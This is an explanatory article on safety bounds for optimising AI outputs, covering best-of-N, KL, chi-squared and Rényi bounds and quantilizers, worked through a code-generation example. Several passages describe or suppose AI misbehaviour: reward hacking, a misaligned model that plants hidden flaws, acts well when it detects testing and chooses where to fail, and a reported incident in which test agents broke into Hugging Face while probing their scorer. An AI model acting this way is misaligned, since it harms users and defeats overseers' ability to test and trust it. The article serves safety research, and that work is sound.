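# Bounding the probability of rare catastrophic outputs under search and optimisation pressure

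## Rare harmful outputs that score as well as good ones

Developers optimise an AI system's outputs by scoring them, then either training the system to produce high-scoring outputs or generating many outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. This works as long as better outputs get higher scores. But if a very harmful output scores as high as a good one, optimising for high scores may produce it. Researchers study how much optimisation can raise the probability of such an output, and which procedures put an upper bound on that probability.

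The score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want, and it can be wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems. In many of them, a system satisfied its objective as written but not as intended. The paper gives the example of a household robot that is meant to minimise visible clutter and might hide things in the wrong cabinets. Researchers call this reward hacking. For systems that select among finished outputs, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the average true reward falling while the average proxy reward keeps rising, once selection passes some strength. This definition concerns averages, but a one-in-a-million disaster can become a thousand times more likely and barely change a measured average. A developer who tracks only average quality may therefore see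 steady improvement while the risk grows.

### A program with a hidden flaw

Suppose a language model writes programs, and a test suite scores each program by the share of tests it passes. One program in a million will wipe its owner's records months after installation, and no test covers that behaviour.

The base distribution is the distribution of the model's outputs before any selection. In practice, the model is often one that developers have trained to imitate people. The catastrophe set contains the outputs whose harm is unacceptable even once, including the programs with the record-wiping flaw. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, similarly defines a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. The base rate, written p, is the probability that a single draw from the base distribution falls in the catastrophe set. In this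 example, p = 10⁻⁶. The base rate depends on the requests as well as the model, so it may change when the model receives a new kind of request.

Now the developers add a search. For each request, they draw N = 1,000 programs from the base distribution and keep the one with the highest proxy reward, choosing at random among ties. This is best-of-N, perhaps the simplest form of optimisation in use. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that it uses only the ranking of the scores. Doubling every score, for example, would not affect the selection.

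Optimisation pressure is how strongly a procedure favours high-scoring outputs. Researchers measure it by how far the procedure moves from the base distribution, often using the KL divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability after optimisation to its probability before, averaged over the optimised outputs. For best-of-N, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an upper bound on the divergence from Beirami and colleagues, log N − (N − 1)/N. The bound is zero at N = 1 and about 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at N = 1,000, where each doubling of N adds only about 0.7. It grows slowly but has no limit as N increases.

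### What the score does to the flaw

The probability that the developers keep a flawed program depends on how the score relates to the flaw, so the 5.9 nats alone do not determine it.

If the score is statistically independent of the flaw, so that flawed programs have the same spread of scores as sound ones, search gives the developers better programs without changing the risk. A pool of 1,000 contains 0.001 flawed programs on average, and each program has a one in 1,000 chance of scoring highest, so the probability of selecting a flawed one is still 10⁻⁶.

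Even if no test covers the flaw, the flaw may not be independent of the score. Suppose that one sound program in ten passes every test, while flawed programs always pass, perhaps because the model only produces the flaw in long, polished programs that score well for other reasons. A pool of 1,000 will nearly always contain about a hundred programs with full scores, and best-of-N picks one of them at random. The flaw is ten times as common among these programs as in the base distribution, so the risk is about 10⁻⁵.

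At the far end of this scale, every flawed program outranks every sound one. One could imagine a flaw that comes from a shortcut which also makes the program run faster, and a score that counts speed. Then the developers keep a flawed program whenever the pool contains at least one. The chance that all N draws are sound is (1 − p)^N, so the risk is

1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000 ≈ 0.001,

a thousand times the base rate. No rule for choosing among those 1,000 draws can do worse, because it cannot keep a program that is not in the pool. More draws do make it worse: with a million per request, the same formula gives 63 per cent.

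The risk can rise even when flawed programs score lower on average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses best-of-N by comparing the highest-scoring correct answers with the highest-scoring incorrect ones. When scores are normally distributed, the best incorrect answer can outscore the best correct one despite a lower mean, if the incorrect scores are spread widely enough. Suppose sound programs have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while flawed programs have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. A flawed program drawn at random usually scores worse than a sound one. But the best of 1,000 sound programs typically scores about 3.2, and a flawed program has about a 3% chance of beating that, compared with less than 0.1% for a sound one. The risk of selecting a flawed program is then roughly thirty times p.

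*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-N with an imperfect reward model suffers from reward hacking once N is large. But Gui and colleagues examined real pools of candidate answers across several kinds of task and several learned reward models, and found that failures among the top-scoring answers were rare. All of them occurred in code generation, which is also the setting of the example here. However, their tasks have answers that someone can verify, and a one-in-a-million flaw that no checker covers would not show up in such data. The rarity of ordinary failures is therefore weak evidence about how rare catastrophic ones are.

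### When the model plants the flaw

So far, the flaw has appeared by accident in random draws from the model. Suppose instead that training has given the model an objective of its own that the flaw serves, and that the model can write the flaw into any program without failing a test. All 1,000 candidates may then contain the flaw, leaving no sound program to select. The risk of choosing a flawed program can approach 1, and it would be just as high with N = 1.

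Such a model might have a measured base rate of 10⁻⁶ because it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, in which case the developers have measured p on a distribution that no longer applies. Alternatively, the rate may be accurate, but the failures may occur on the requests where they do more harm. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes this point in its alignment team's research agenda (2025) about guarantees from learning theory, which typically cover all but a small fraction ε of cases. The standard theory treats those failures as randomly scattered, but in the worst case for safety, the model controls where they fall. A model that may fail once in a million uses, and can choose which use, would fail on the request where failure matters most.

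A misaligned model can do harm without scoring badly. Pfau and Irving's *Unexploitable search* (2025) starts from the observation that tasks like coding have many correct solutions, and that a misaligned model can choose the ones that enable later exploits.

Methods for limiting the risk therefore differ in what they assume about the source of the flaw. One approach caps how much more likely selection can make any given output. This is useful when flaws are accidental and p, the probability of a flawed output before selection, is small, because the risk is then at most a known multiple of p. The cap helps little if the base distribution already comes from a model that plants flaws. Methods that make a model choose at random among equally good solutions address planted flaws, but they require their own assumptions. Any calculation using p also requires knowing its value, and UK AISI's *Probabilistic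 Methods* notes that ordinary small-sample benchmarks cannot measure events this rare.

Optimisation against a scorer has already led to real harm. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack and concludes that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists reward hacking as a primary driver and adds that the agents' efforts did not improve their scores. The incident shows how optimisation against a scorer can lead to harm, but it doesn't provide a base rate. The agents exchanged messages and adopted one another's goals, so the 700 attackers are far from independent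 samples.

### Many uses, and harm that nobody can undo

The expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the risk per use. A risk of one in a million may be negligible for one program, but a popular coding system may serve millions of requests. The table shows the expected number of failures in the example when every request uses best-of-1,000.

| Relation between score and flaw | Risk per use | Expected failures in a million uses | Uses after which at least one failure is more likely than not |
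|---|---|---|---|
| Score independent of the flaw | 0.000001 | 1 | about 693,000 |
| Flawed programs always rank first | about 0.001 | about 1,000 | about 693 |
| Model plants the flaw at will | up to 1 | up to 1,000,000 | as few as 1 |

The expected numbers hold whether or not the failures are connected. For the accidental flaws, the last column assumes that uses are independent. This is optimistic in one respect, because if a thousand customers ask for nearly the same program and the model tends to make a particular mistake, the failures will occur together.

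Whether a thousand failures in a million uses is tolerable depends on how much harm each failure does. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. In his formal version, ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions that pass before the developers can retrain the system on what happened. The goal is for the system to fall short of a fully aligned one by at most a constant times ρk√T over T decisions. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision would then shrink towards zero as T grows, even if the system makes mistakes and has to learn from them.

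The goal is meaningful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If the flaw in the example took its owner an hour to repair, ρ would be small, and a thousand failures would be a nuisance that the developers could train away. But the flaw permanently wipes records, so ρ is large. In such a high-stakes setting, even one failure is too many, and retraining can't undo the harm to the people affected.

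How much harm a model's errors can cause depends on the deployment as well as the model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out a structured argument that an AI research agent would be safe to use inside a company. One part of the argument is that training keeps the agent's error rate below some ε. A separate part is that the agent cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate. To support this second claim, the sketch places the agent in a data centre with no outside connection, lets it run for a fixed period such as twelve hours, and resets the data centre afterwards. The same agent with the same ε would need a different argument if it were connected to a hospital's live systems.

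Christiano says explicitly that low stakes do not guarantee safety. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that every big change has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people could not understand what each piece was doing. He concentrates on low stakes first partly because researchers can define that half of the problem, but do not quite know how to formulate the other half, which is handling catastrophes.

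Training on average performance does little for that other half. In the example, only about one in a thousand batches of 1,000 programs contains a flawed one, so nearly all batches carry no information about the flaw, even if the developers could recognise it. For high-stakes settings, UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response takes effect by itself. It is easier to see how this would work for a numerical estimate than for a program, because somebody eventually has to run one particular program.

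Suppose the owners of the coding system want at most a one per cent chance of even one disaster over a million uses. They need a risk of about 10⁻⁸ per use, a hundredth of the base rate. Selection by a score that is independent of the flaw cannot reduce the risk to that level, whatever the value of N. To meet their target, they would have to lower p itself, find a check that detects the flaw, or let the system answer fewer requests.

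## How much selection can raise the probability of a rare event

In the worst case for best-of-1,000, every flawed program outranks every sound one, and the risk is a thousand times the base rate. Developers seldom know whether they are in that case, because they cannot compare the scores with a flaw they have not found. An exact formula for the risk requires knowing how the scores relate to the flaw. Three bounds hold whatever that relation is, and they depend only on the base rate p and the distance between the base distribution and the optimised policy (the distribution of outputs after selection or training).

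### The top of the score range

Each program has a quantile u between 0 and 1, which is the share of draws from the base distribution that score lower. If programs tie, we spread them at random over the quantiles they occupy together. A single draw is then equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N draws lands below u only if all N draws do, which has probability u^N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive the exact distribution of best-of-N outputs from this fact in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. The density of the winning quantile is the derivative of u^N, which is N·u^(N−1).

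Now let h(u) be the share of harmful outputs among those at quantile u. Its average over all quantiles is p. The probability that best-of-N returns a harmful output is

risk = ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1)·h(u) du.

For N = 1,000, the weight N·u^(N−1) exceeds 1 only when u is above about 0.993. Selection therefore makes programs in the top 0.7 per cent by score more likely and all others less likely. More than 99 per cent of the winners come from the top 0.5 per cent.

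The formula gives the same results as the earlier cases. If h equals p at every quantile, the risk is p. If the flawed programs are exactly the top-scoring fraction p, the risk is 1 − (1 − p)^N. It also covers cases where search makes the system safer. If every flawed program scored below the 98.8th percentile, best-of-1,000 would cut the risk to less than a hundredth of p, and the owners of the coding system would meet their target of 10⁻⁸ per use.

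The risk can be close to its maximum even if some sound programs outrank flawed ones. Suppose the flawed programs are scattered at random through the top 0.1 per cent of scores. One program in a thousand in that range is then flawed, and 63 per cent of the winners come from that range, so the risk is about 0.0006. A developer who knows only that p = 10⁻⁶ cannot tell this case from the harmless ones, because p is an average over all scores and the search selects almost entirely from a small fraction at the top.

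### A cap on the density ratio

The density ratio of an output is its probability under the optimised policy divided by its probability under the base distribution. If no output has a ratio above M, then each member of the catastrophe set is at most M times as likely as before. Adding up over the set gives

risk ≤ M·p.

For best-of-N, M is at most N. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) write the ratio as a product of two factors in *BOND*, a method for training a model to imitate its own best-of-N outputs. The first factor is the share of base outputs that score no better than the given output, raised to the power N − 1, so it cannot exceed 1. The second corrects for drawing the same output more than once and lies between 1 and N. Best-of-1,000 therefore has M = 1,000, and the bound on the risk is 0.001. The exact worst case is 0.0009995, so the bound is nearly tight.

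The same argument supports guarantees about copyright. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) discusses a definition that caps a model's density ratio relative to a "safe" model trained without access to a particular work. The paper explains that the definition is appealing because it limits the probability of infringing output relative to the safe model's. But the paper also proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still enable verbatim copying. A cap on a ratio gives little protection on any prompt where the reference model is already likely to produce the forbidden output.

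Repeated selection multiplies the cap. Sessa and colleagues point out that applying best-of-N to outputs that already follow the best-of-N distribution is equivalent to applying best-of-N² to the original distribution. They use this to train in many small rounds, for example with N = 2. If the model learned each round perfectly, ten rounds of best-of-2 would amount to best-of-1,024. Two rounds of best-of-1,000 would amount to best-of-1,000,000, for which M·p = 1 and the bound is useless. Developers who record only the size of the latest round would therefore underestimate the cap.

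### When only the average squared ratio is known

The largest density ratio can be hard to establish for a trained policy. A bound on the chi-squared divergence, χ², is a weaker requirement. χ² is the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1 under the base distribution.

To get a bound from it, write L for the density ratio, and let c equal 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The increase in risk, risk − p, equals the average of (L − 1)(c − p) over the base distribution. This is the covariance of L and c. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, here √χ² and √(p(1 − p)). Hence

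risk ≤ p + √(p(1 − p)·χ²).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that χ² for best-of-N is at most (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), or about 499 at N = 1,000. The bound on the risk is then about 0.022.

That is 22 times the density-ratio bound for the same procedure. A policy with χ² = 499 could make flawed programs about 22,000 times more likely and every sound program about 2 per cent less likely. Best-of-1,000 cannot do this, but knowing only its χ² is not enough to rule it out.

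### What a KL budget permits

The bound for KL divergence follows from the data-processing inequality, which states that processing the outputs of two distributions in the same way cannot increase the divergence between them. For example, a summary of an output gives no more evidence about which distribution produced it than the full output does. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the inequality to extend a KL limit on a model's outputs to the actions those outputs cause.

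Here, the summary is a single fact about each output: catastrophic or not. The base distribution becomes a coin that shows "catastrophic" with probability p, and the optimised policy becomes a coin that shows it with probability r, the risk. If the policy's KL divergence from the base distribution is K, the inequality gives

r·ln(r/p) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

Separate the terms that contain p. The left side equals r·ln(1/p) + (1 − r)·ln(1/(1 − p)), minus the entropy of a coin with probability r. The second term is never negative and the entropy is at most ln 2, so

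r ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

For best-of-1,000, K is at most about 5.9 nats, and ln(1/p) is 13.8. The bound is 6.6/13.8, so a KL budget as large as that of best-of-1,000 allows a probability of catastrophe of about 0.48 on each use.

A policy that comes this close to even odds does exist, so the result is not just the product of a loose proof. For each program, the policy draws from the flawed programs in the base distribution with probability 0.478 and otherwise from the sound ones, keeping the base proportions within each group. Every flawed program is then about 478,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 13.1. Every sound program is about half as likely, with a logarithm of −0.65. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms under the policy: 0.478 × 13.1 − 0.522 × 0.65 ≈ 5.9 nats.

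A small divergence can make a rare disaster much more likely, because divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. The logarithm of 478,000 is less than twice the logarithm of 1,000. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) shows that a distribution conditioned on an event A has a divergence of exactly −ln P(A) from the original. A policy that writes only flawed programs therefore has a divergence of 13.8 nats, and one that writes them nearly half the time has less than half that divergence.

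Ordinary optimisation can produce the coin-tossing policy. When training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, the optimal policy multiplies each output's base probability by exp(score/β) and rescales. If all sound programs have the same score and all flawed ones score one point higher, then with β ≈ 0.073 the optimal policy is exactly the coin-tossing one. Real scores rarely reward flaws in this way, but a bound that ignores the score has to allow for it.

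Much smaller budgets do give protection, but the simplified formula doesn't show this. It gives 5 per cent even at K = 0, because it replaces the entropy with its largest possible value. The inequality with both coins is tighter for small K, and guarantees a risk of at most 0.001 when K is at most about 0.0059 nats, a thousandth of the divergence of best-of-1,000.

A KL limit can also give a useful multiplicative bound if the developers know how the logarithm of the density ratio is distributed. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) proves such a result when this logarithm stays close to its average. The ratio is then barely larger than the KL divergence would suggest, except in a fraction δ of the policy's outputs, and the bound adds δ to account for those outputs. For best-of-1,000, the logarithm averages at most 5.9 and never exceeds 6.9, so δ can be zero. For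 the coin-tossing policy, the outputs with unusually large ratios are the flawed programs, which make up 48 per cent of its output, so δ is the same risk that the developers wanted to bound.

This condition matters for systems that guarantee closeness in KL. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) limits how far a capable model's text may diverge in total, measured mainly by KL, from that of a model trained only on permissively licensed material. This limit controls the average difference across all text. It gives a useful limit on one rare passage only if the budget is very small or there is evidence that the ratios do not vary much.

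### The Rényi family

Rényi divergence connects the three measures. At an order α above 1, it is the logarithm of the average of L^α over the base distribution, divided by α − 1. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the special cases. The divergence approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α grows without limit. It never decreases as α rises. Higher powers give more weight to the outputs whose probability has grown most, so a policy that makes a rare output much more likely is less able to keep the divergence small.

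A bound for every order appears in a paper about a different problem, in which identical devices must settle on different roles. Zhang, Combes and Yang (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels*, prove it in a few lines with Hölder's inequality, a generalisation of the covariance argument above. If D is the Rényi divergence of order α, then

risk ≤ (p·e^D)^((α−1)/α).

As α goes to infinity, the bound becomes M·p. At α = 2 it is √(p(1 + χ²)), which is about 0.0224 in the running example, where the covariance argument gives 0.0223. As α approaches 1, which is the KL case, the exponent goes to zero and the bound goes to 1, so KL needed a separate argument.

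Intermediate Rényi orders are useful when nobody can cap the largest ratio. With Mroueh's formula for the Rényi divergence of best-of-N, the bound for the example falls to about 0.0029 at order 5 and 0.0016 at order 10. A developer who can limit the average of a high power of the ratio therefore gets most of the benefit of capping its maximum.

The table compares the three main bounds for best-of-1,000, and shows what happens if the developers make the base model safer.

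| Measure of distance | Value for best-of-1,000 | Bound at p = 10⁻⁶ | Bound at p = 10⁻⁹ | Bound at p = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |
| Chi-squared divergence | about 499 | 0.022 | 0.0007 | 0.00002 |
| KL divergence | at most about 5.9 nats | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Making the flaw a million times rarer divides the density-ratio bound by a million, the chi-squared bound by a thousand and the KL bound by two. The density-ratio bound guarantees the owners' target of 10⁻⁸ per use only if p is at most 10⁻¹¹, which would be hard to achieve and harder to verify. For the same target, a bound based only on the KL divergence of best-of-1,000 would require p to be about e^(−590,000,000), which no evidence could establish.

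### Is the KL formula for best-of-N right?

Many papers have treated ln N − (N − 1)/N, the source of the 5.9 nats, as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N, but it is only an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues show this using a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As N grows, best-of-N returns the higher-scoring output almost every time, and the divergence levels off at ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps rising.

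The formula fails when the search draws the same output repeatedly, because extra draws then add little. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. At N = 1,000, the formula is accurate to within 0.01 nats if every output has a probability below about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Long programs may well meet this condition, but short factual answers do not. In tests with Gemma 9B, a small Google model, Beirami and colleagues found that the formula gave results well above the true value even at N ≈ 20 for prompts such as a request for the capital of France.

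The original proof assumes finitely many outputs with no tied scores. Mroueh extends the result to ties and continuous outputs, again using the data-processing inequality. The original formula is exact when each output has a different score and scores vary continuously.

For safety purposes this error is harmless, because putting too large a K into the bound overstates the risk. The true distance can be far below the standard figures, as it is when a tenth of all programs pass every test. Best-of-1,000 then almost always returns a random program from that tenth, so the largest density ratio is about 10, χ² about 9 and K about 2.3 nats. The three bounds become 0.00001, 0.003 and 0.22. The first equals the risk calculated directly for flawed programs that always pass, while the KL bound is still more than 20,000 times too high.

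Measuring the divergence instead of using the formula can also mislead. Beirami and colleagues give an example with five possible outputs, in which the highest-scoring one has a base probability of 10⁻⁴. The divergence levels off early and stays flat until N reaches about 10,000, when the search begins to find the rare output, so a flat curve does not show that more search is harmless. Sampling can miss the rare flaw's contribution to the divergence. If a policy has raised the probability of the flaw from 10⁻⁶ to 0.001 and left the relative probabilities of all other outputs unchanged, there is a 61 per cent chance that 500 draws from it contain no flawed program, and the estimated divergence would then be practically zero.

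### An imitator is not the people it imitates

All three bounds are useful only when p is known to be small. If developers can show only that fewer than one program in a thousand is flawed, M·p for best-of-1,000 can be as high as 1. If a model already plants the flaw in half of its programs, a KL divergence of 0.69 nats is enough for it to plant the flaw in all of them.

A subtler mistake is to infer p from the behaviour of trusted people. The programmers whose work trained the model may never have written a record-wiping program, but a policy that stays close to the model can still be far from those programmers. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why. Training an imitator keeps the divergence of the trusted people from the imitator small, and a KL penalty keeps the divergence of the optimised policy from the imitator small. Neither limits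 the divergence of the optimised policy from the people. If the people never take some action and the imitator takes it once in a million times, an optimised policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the people.

Cohen and colleagues then show how an optimiser could use the gap. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, and more weight to simpler ones. One hypothesis is that people behave normally until some new event occurs and then do whatever maximises the reward. No past data contradict this hypothesis, because the event has never occurred, so the imitator must keep giving it a weight that depends on how short its description is. The optimised policy can therefore follow the hypothesis after the event while adding only a limited, one-off amount to its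 KL divergence from the imitator. More training data help only by making simple new events scarcer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

They also ran an experiment, because real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a dialogue and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The open model Mixtral served as both the base policy and the student. The agent had a fixed KL budget for each conversation, and it learned that it could reliably get a neutral score if both sides said nothing. With 20 nats, it incurred most of its KL divergence early on, after which staying silent added little. With 10 nats, it managed this only some of the time. A language model judge rated the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat agent's in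 85 per cent.

The result shows that training used its budget on silence, a simple behaviour that people would rarely choose in a chat. Cohen and colleagues note that e^10 is about 22,000, and doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations behind the training data had a teacher who behaved this way. But silence is not a catastrophe, and the result does not show that a trained model would find a one-in-a-million disaster.

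The paper's suggested remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the trusted people, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator is no more likely than the trusted people to take any given action, so a policy within a KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the people. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator at scale, so the proposal remains untested.

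### When training moves the policy too far

Cohen and colleagues write that a KL limit keeps bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy, but this depends on the size of the limit. For an outcome with base probability p = 10⁻⁶, a limit of 10 nats gives a bound of 0.77, and a limit of 20 nats gives no useful bound because 13.8 nats is enough to make the outcome certain. An outcome with a base probability of exactly zero stays impossible under any finite limit. Cohen and colleagues also show that total variation distance, another common measure, is a worse choice because the policy can then put all its added probability on actions that maximise the reward, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of trusted people.

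Budgets need to be added up over the whole output. The KL divergence of a text is the expected sum of the divergences of its tokens, the word fragments a model produces one at a time, so 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Density ratios multiply across tokens, so even if no token becomes more than 1 per cent more likely at any step, a text of 1,000 tokens can become about 21,000 times more likely. In the dialogue experiment, the agent was silent for at least as large a share of its turns in longer conversations as in shorter ones with the same total budget, even though the divergence per token was smaller.

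Developers often limit the KL divergence averaged over many requests, but a low average can still allow a high risk on individual prompts. An average of 0.0059 nats keeps the overall risk below about 0.001. With that average, the policy could be unchanged on 999 prompts in a thousand and diverge by 5.9 nats on the remaining one. The customer who sends that prompt could then face almost even odds of a flawed program.

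The training objective sometimes caps the density ratio of a trained policy. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and training reaches the ideal result for penalty strength β, no density ratio exceeds e^(1/β). With β = 0.1, M ≈ 22,000 and the risk is at most 0.022. With β = 0.05, M is about 485 million and the bound is vacuous. The argument fails if scores have no upper limit, and Mroueh notes that most learned reward models are unbounded by construction. It also fails if training stops short of the ideal result, because the objective then no longer determines any particular output's ratio. Best-of-N avoids both problems because its cap of N holds for any scores and the developers choose N.

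## Quantilizers, which sample from the top fraction instead of taking the maximum

Best-of-N caps the density ratio at N, but a quantilizer reaches a higher average proxy reward under the same cap. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in 2015. A q-quantilizer ranks the outputs of the base distribution by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.001, the coding system in the example would return a random program from the top 0.1 per cent.

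MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, or settling for a good enough option. Its example is an AI system that has to cure cancer and could lower cancer rates by spreading another fatal illness. People would hardly ever choose that plan, so it has a tiny probability under a base distribution of human actions, and a quantilizer is unlikely to pick it however well it scores.

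### How to draw from the top fraction

For each request, the developers need a threshold score that a fraction q of base draws exceed. They can estimate it by scoring a large sample. The system then draws outputs until one exceeds the threshold, and returns it. This takes 1/q draws on average, or 1,000 in the example.

If many outputs score exactly at the threshold, the system randomly accepts just enough of them for all accepted outputs to make up a share q of the base distribution. Outputs above the threshold become 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, and outputs below it are never returned. With q = 1, the system imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser that returns the highest-scoring output the base distribution can produce.

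### A bound for every kind of hidden harm

Let c(a) be the harm that an output a causes and the proxy reward ignores. It can be any function that is never negative. Write γ(a) for the output's probability under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Since Q(a) is at most γ(a)/q for every output,

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ γ(a)·c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. If c equals 1 for catastrophic outputs and 0 for all others, the expected harm is the risk, so

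risk ≤ p/q.

This is the density-ratio bound with M = 1/q, and for the example it gives 0.001.

The proof assumes only that c is never negative, so developers don't have to know which harms they have overlooked. The bound also covers harms of different sizes. Suppose hidden faults in a random program take its owner one minute to repair on average. Faults in programs from a 0.01-quantilizer then take at most 100 minutes to repair on average, whether that time goes to frequent small bugs or one rare disaster. The bound limits only the average, so a single program can still do far more damage.

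### Why no other policy with this guarantee scores higher

Taylor also proved that no policy has a higher expected proxy reward than the q-quantilizer while keeping expected harm to at most 1/q times that of the base distribution for every possible harm function.

The proof first shows that a policy can satisfy the guarantee for every harm function only if it keeps every density ratio at or below 1/q, meaning that it makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If a policy exceeded this ratio for one output, all the hidden harm might lie in that output, and the policy's expected harm would then exceed the limit.

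The policy's probabilities must add up to 1, and no output a may receive more than γ(a)/q. To get the highest average score, the policy should give the top-scoring output as much probability as the cap allows, then the next one, and so on until the total reaches 1. This happens once the policy has covered the top fraction q of the base distribution, so the policy is a q-quantilizer.

The choice has to be random for the same reason. A policy that always returns one program with a base probability of 10⁻¹² makes that program a trillion times as likely, and if the program is flawed, every user receives the flaw.

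### The same cap as best-of-N

Best-of-1,000 and a quantilizer with q = 0.001 have the same largest density ratio, and both need about 1,000 draws once the quantilizer's threshold is known. The table compares them for continuous scores, with p = 10⁻⁶ as before.

| | Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | Best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| KL divergence | 6.9 nats | 5.9 nats |
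| Chi-squared divergence | 999 | about 499 |
| Average score, if scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 3.37 | 3.24 |
| Risk if flawed programs always rank first | 0.001 | 0.0009995 |
| Risk if flawed programs are scattered through the top 0.1 per cent | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| Risk if flawed programs are scattered between the 99.8th and 99.9th percentiles | 0 | 0.0002 |

The quantilizer is further from the base distribution than best-of-1,000 in KL and chi-squared divergence, but its worst case is practically the same. Every program the quantilizer can return has a density ratio of 1,000, while best-of-1,000 approaches that ratio only at the very top of the score range. A developer who compared the two by KL divergence alone would wrongly conclude that the quantilizer has the weaker guarantee.

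The gain in score is small, and it depends on knowing the threshold. A simpler version needs no threshold. It draws n outputs and picks one at random from the k with the highest scores. On average, np of the n outputs are catastrophic, and each has at most a 1/k chance of being picked, so the risk is at most (n/k)·p. This bound holds exactly, even though the top k of a finite pool only roughly match the top fraction k/n of the base distribution.

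Best-of-N is the case k = 1. If the owners of the coding system keep their pool of 1,000 but choose at random among the ten best programs, the cap falls from 1,000 to 100, and the bound on the risk falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. If scores are normally distributed, the expected score of the chosen program falls from about 3.2 to about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean.

### Ten steps, or one plan with ten steps

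The guarantee weakens when a system quantilizes each decision in a sequence separately. With ten steps at q = 0.1, each step can make an action up to 10 times as likely, so a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. If the system instead draws complete ten-step plans and quantilizes those at q = 0.1, no plan becomes more than 10 times as likely.

Suppose the coding system writes software in ten modules. One draft in ten of each module contains a fragment that is harmless by itself, but ten such fragments together give an intruder access. Under the base distribution, all ten appear together in one system in ten billion. If drafts with such a fragment score highest, quantilizing each module at q = 0.1 puts one in every module, so every finished system gives an intruder access. Quantilizing whole systems at q = 0.1 keeps the probability of this at or below one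 in a billion.

Quantilizing whole systems is safer but gives up much of the improvement. If the ten modules have independent normal scores, quantilizing each one raises the total score by about 17.5 standard deviations of a single module, while quantilizing whole systems at the same q raises it by only about 5.5. Using q = 10⁻¹⁰ for whole systems would recover the difference, but it would take about ten billion drafts of the whole system and bring back the factor of 10¹⁰.

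If the harm from each module doesn't depend on the others, quantilizing step by step causes at most 1/q times the expected total harm of the base distribution, no matter how many modules there are. A thought experiment by Taylor shows how this assumption can fail. A trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and under the base distribution each choice has a probability of one half. Another computer records the trades as zeros and ones, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. Each trade looks safe on its own because quantilizing can at most double its probability, but the full sequence could spell out any program, including a dangerous AI.

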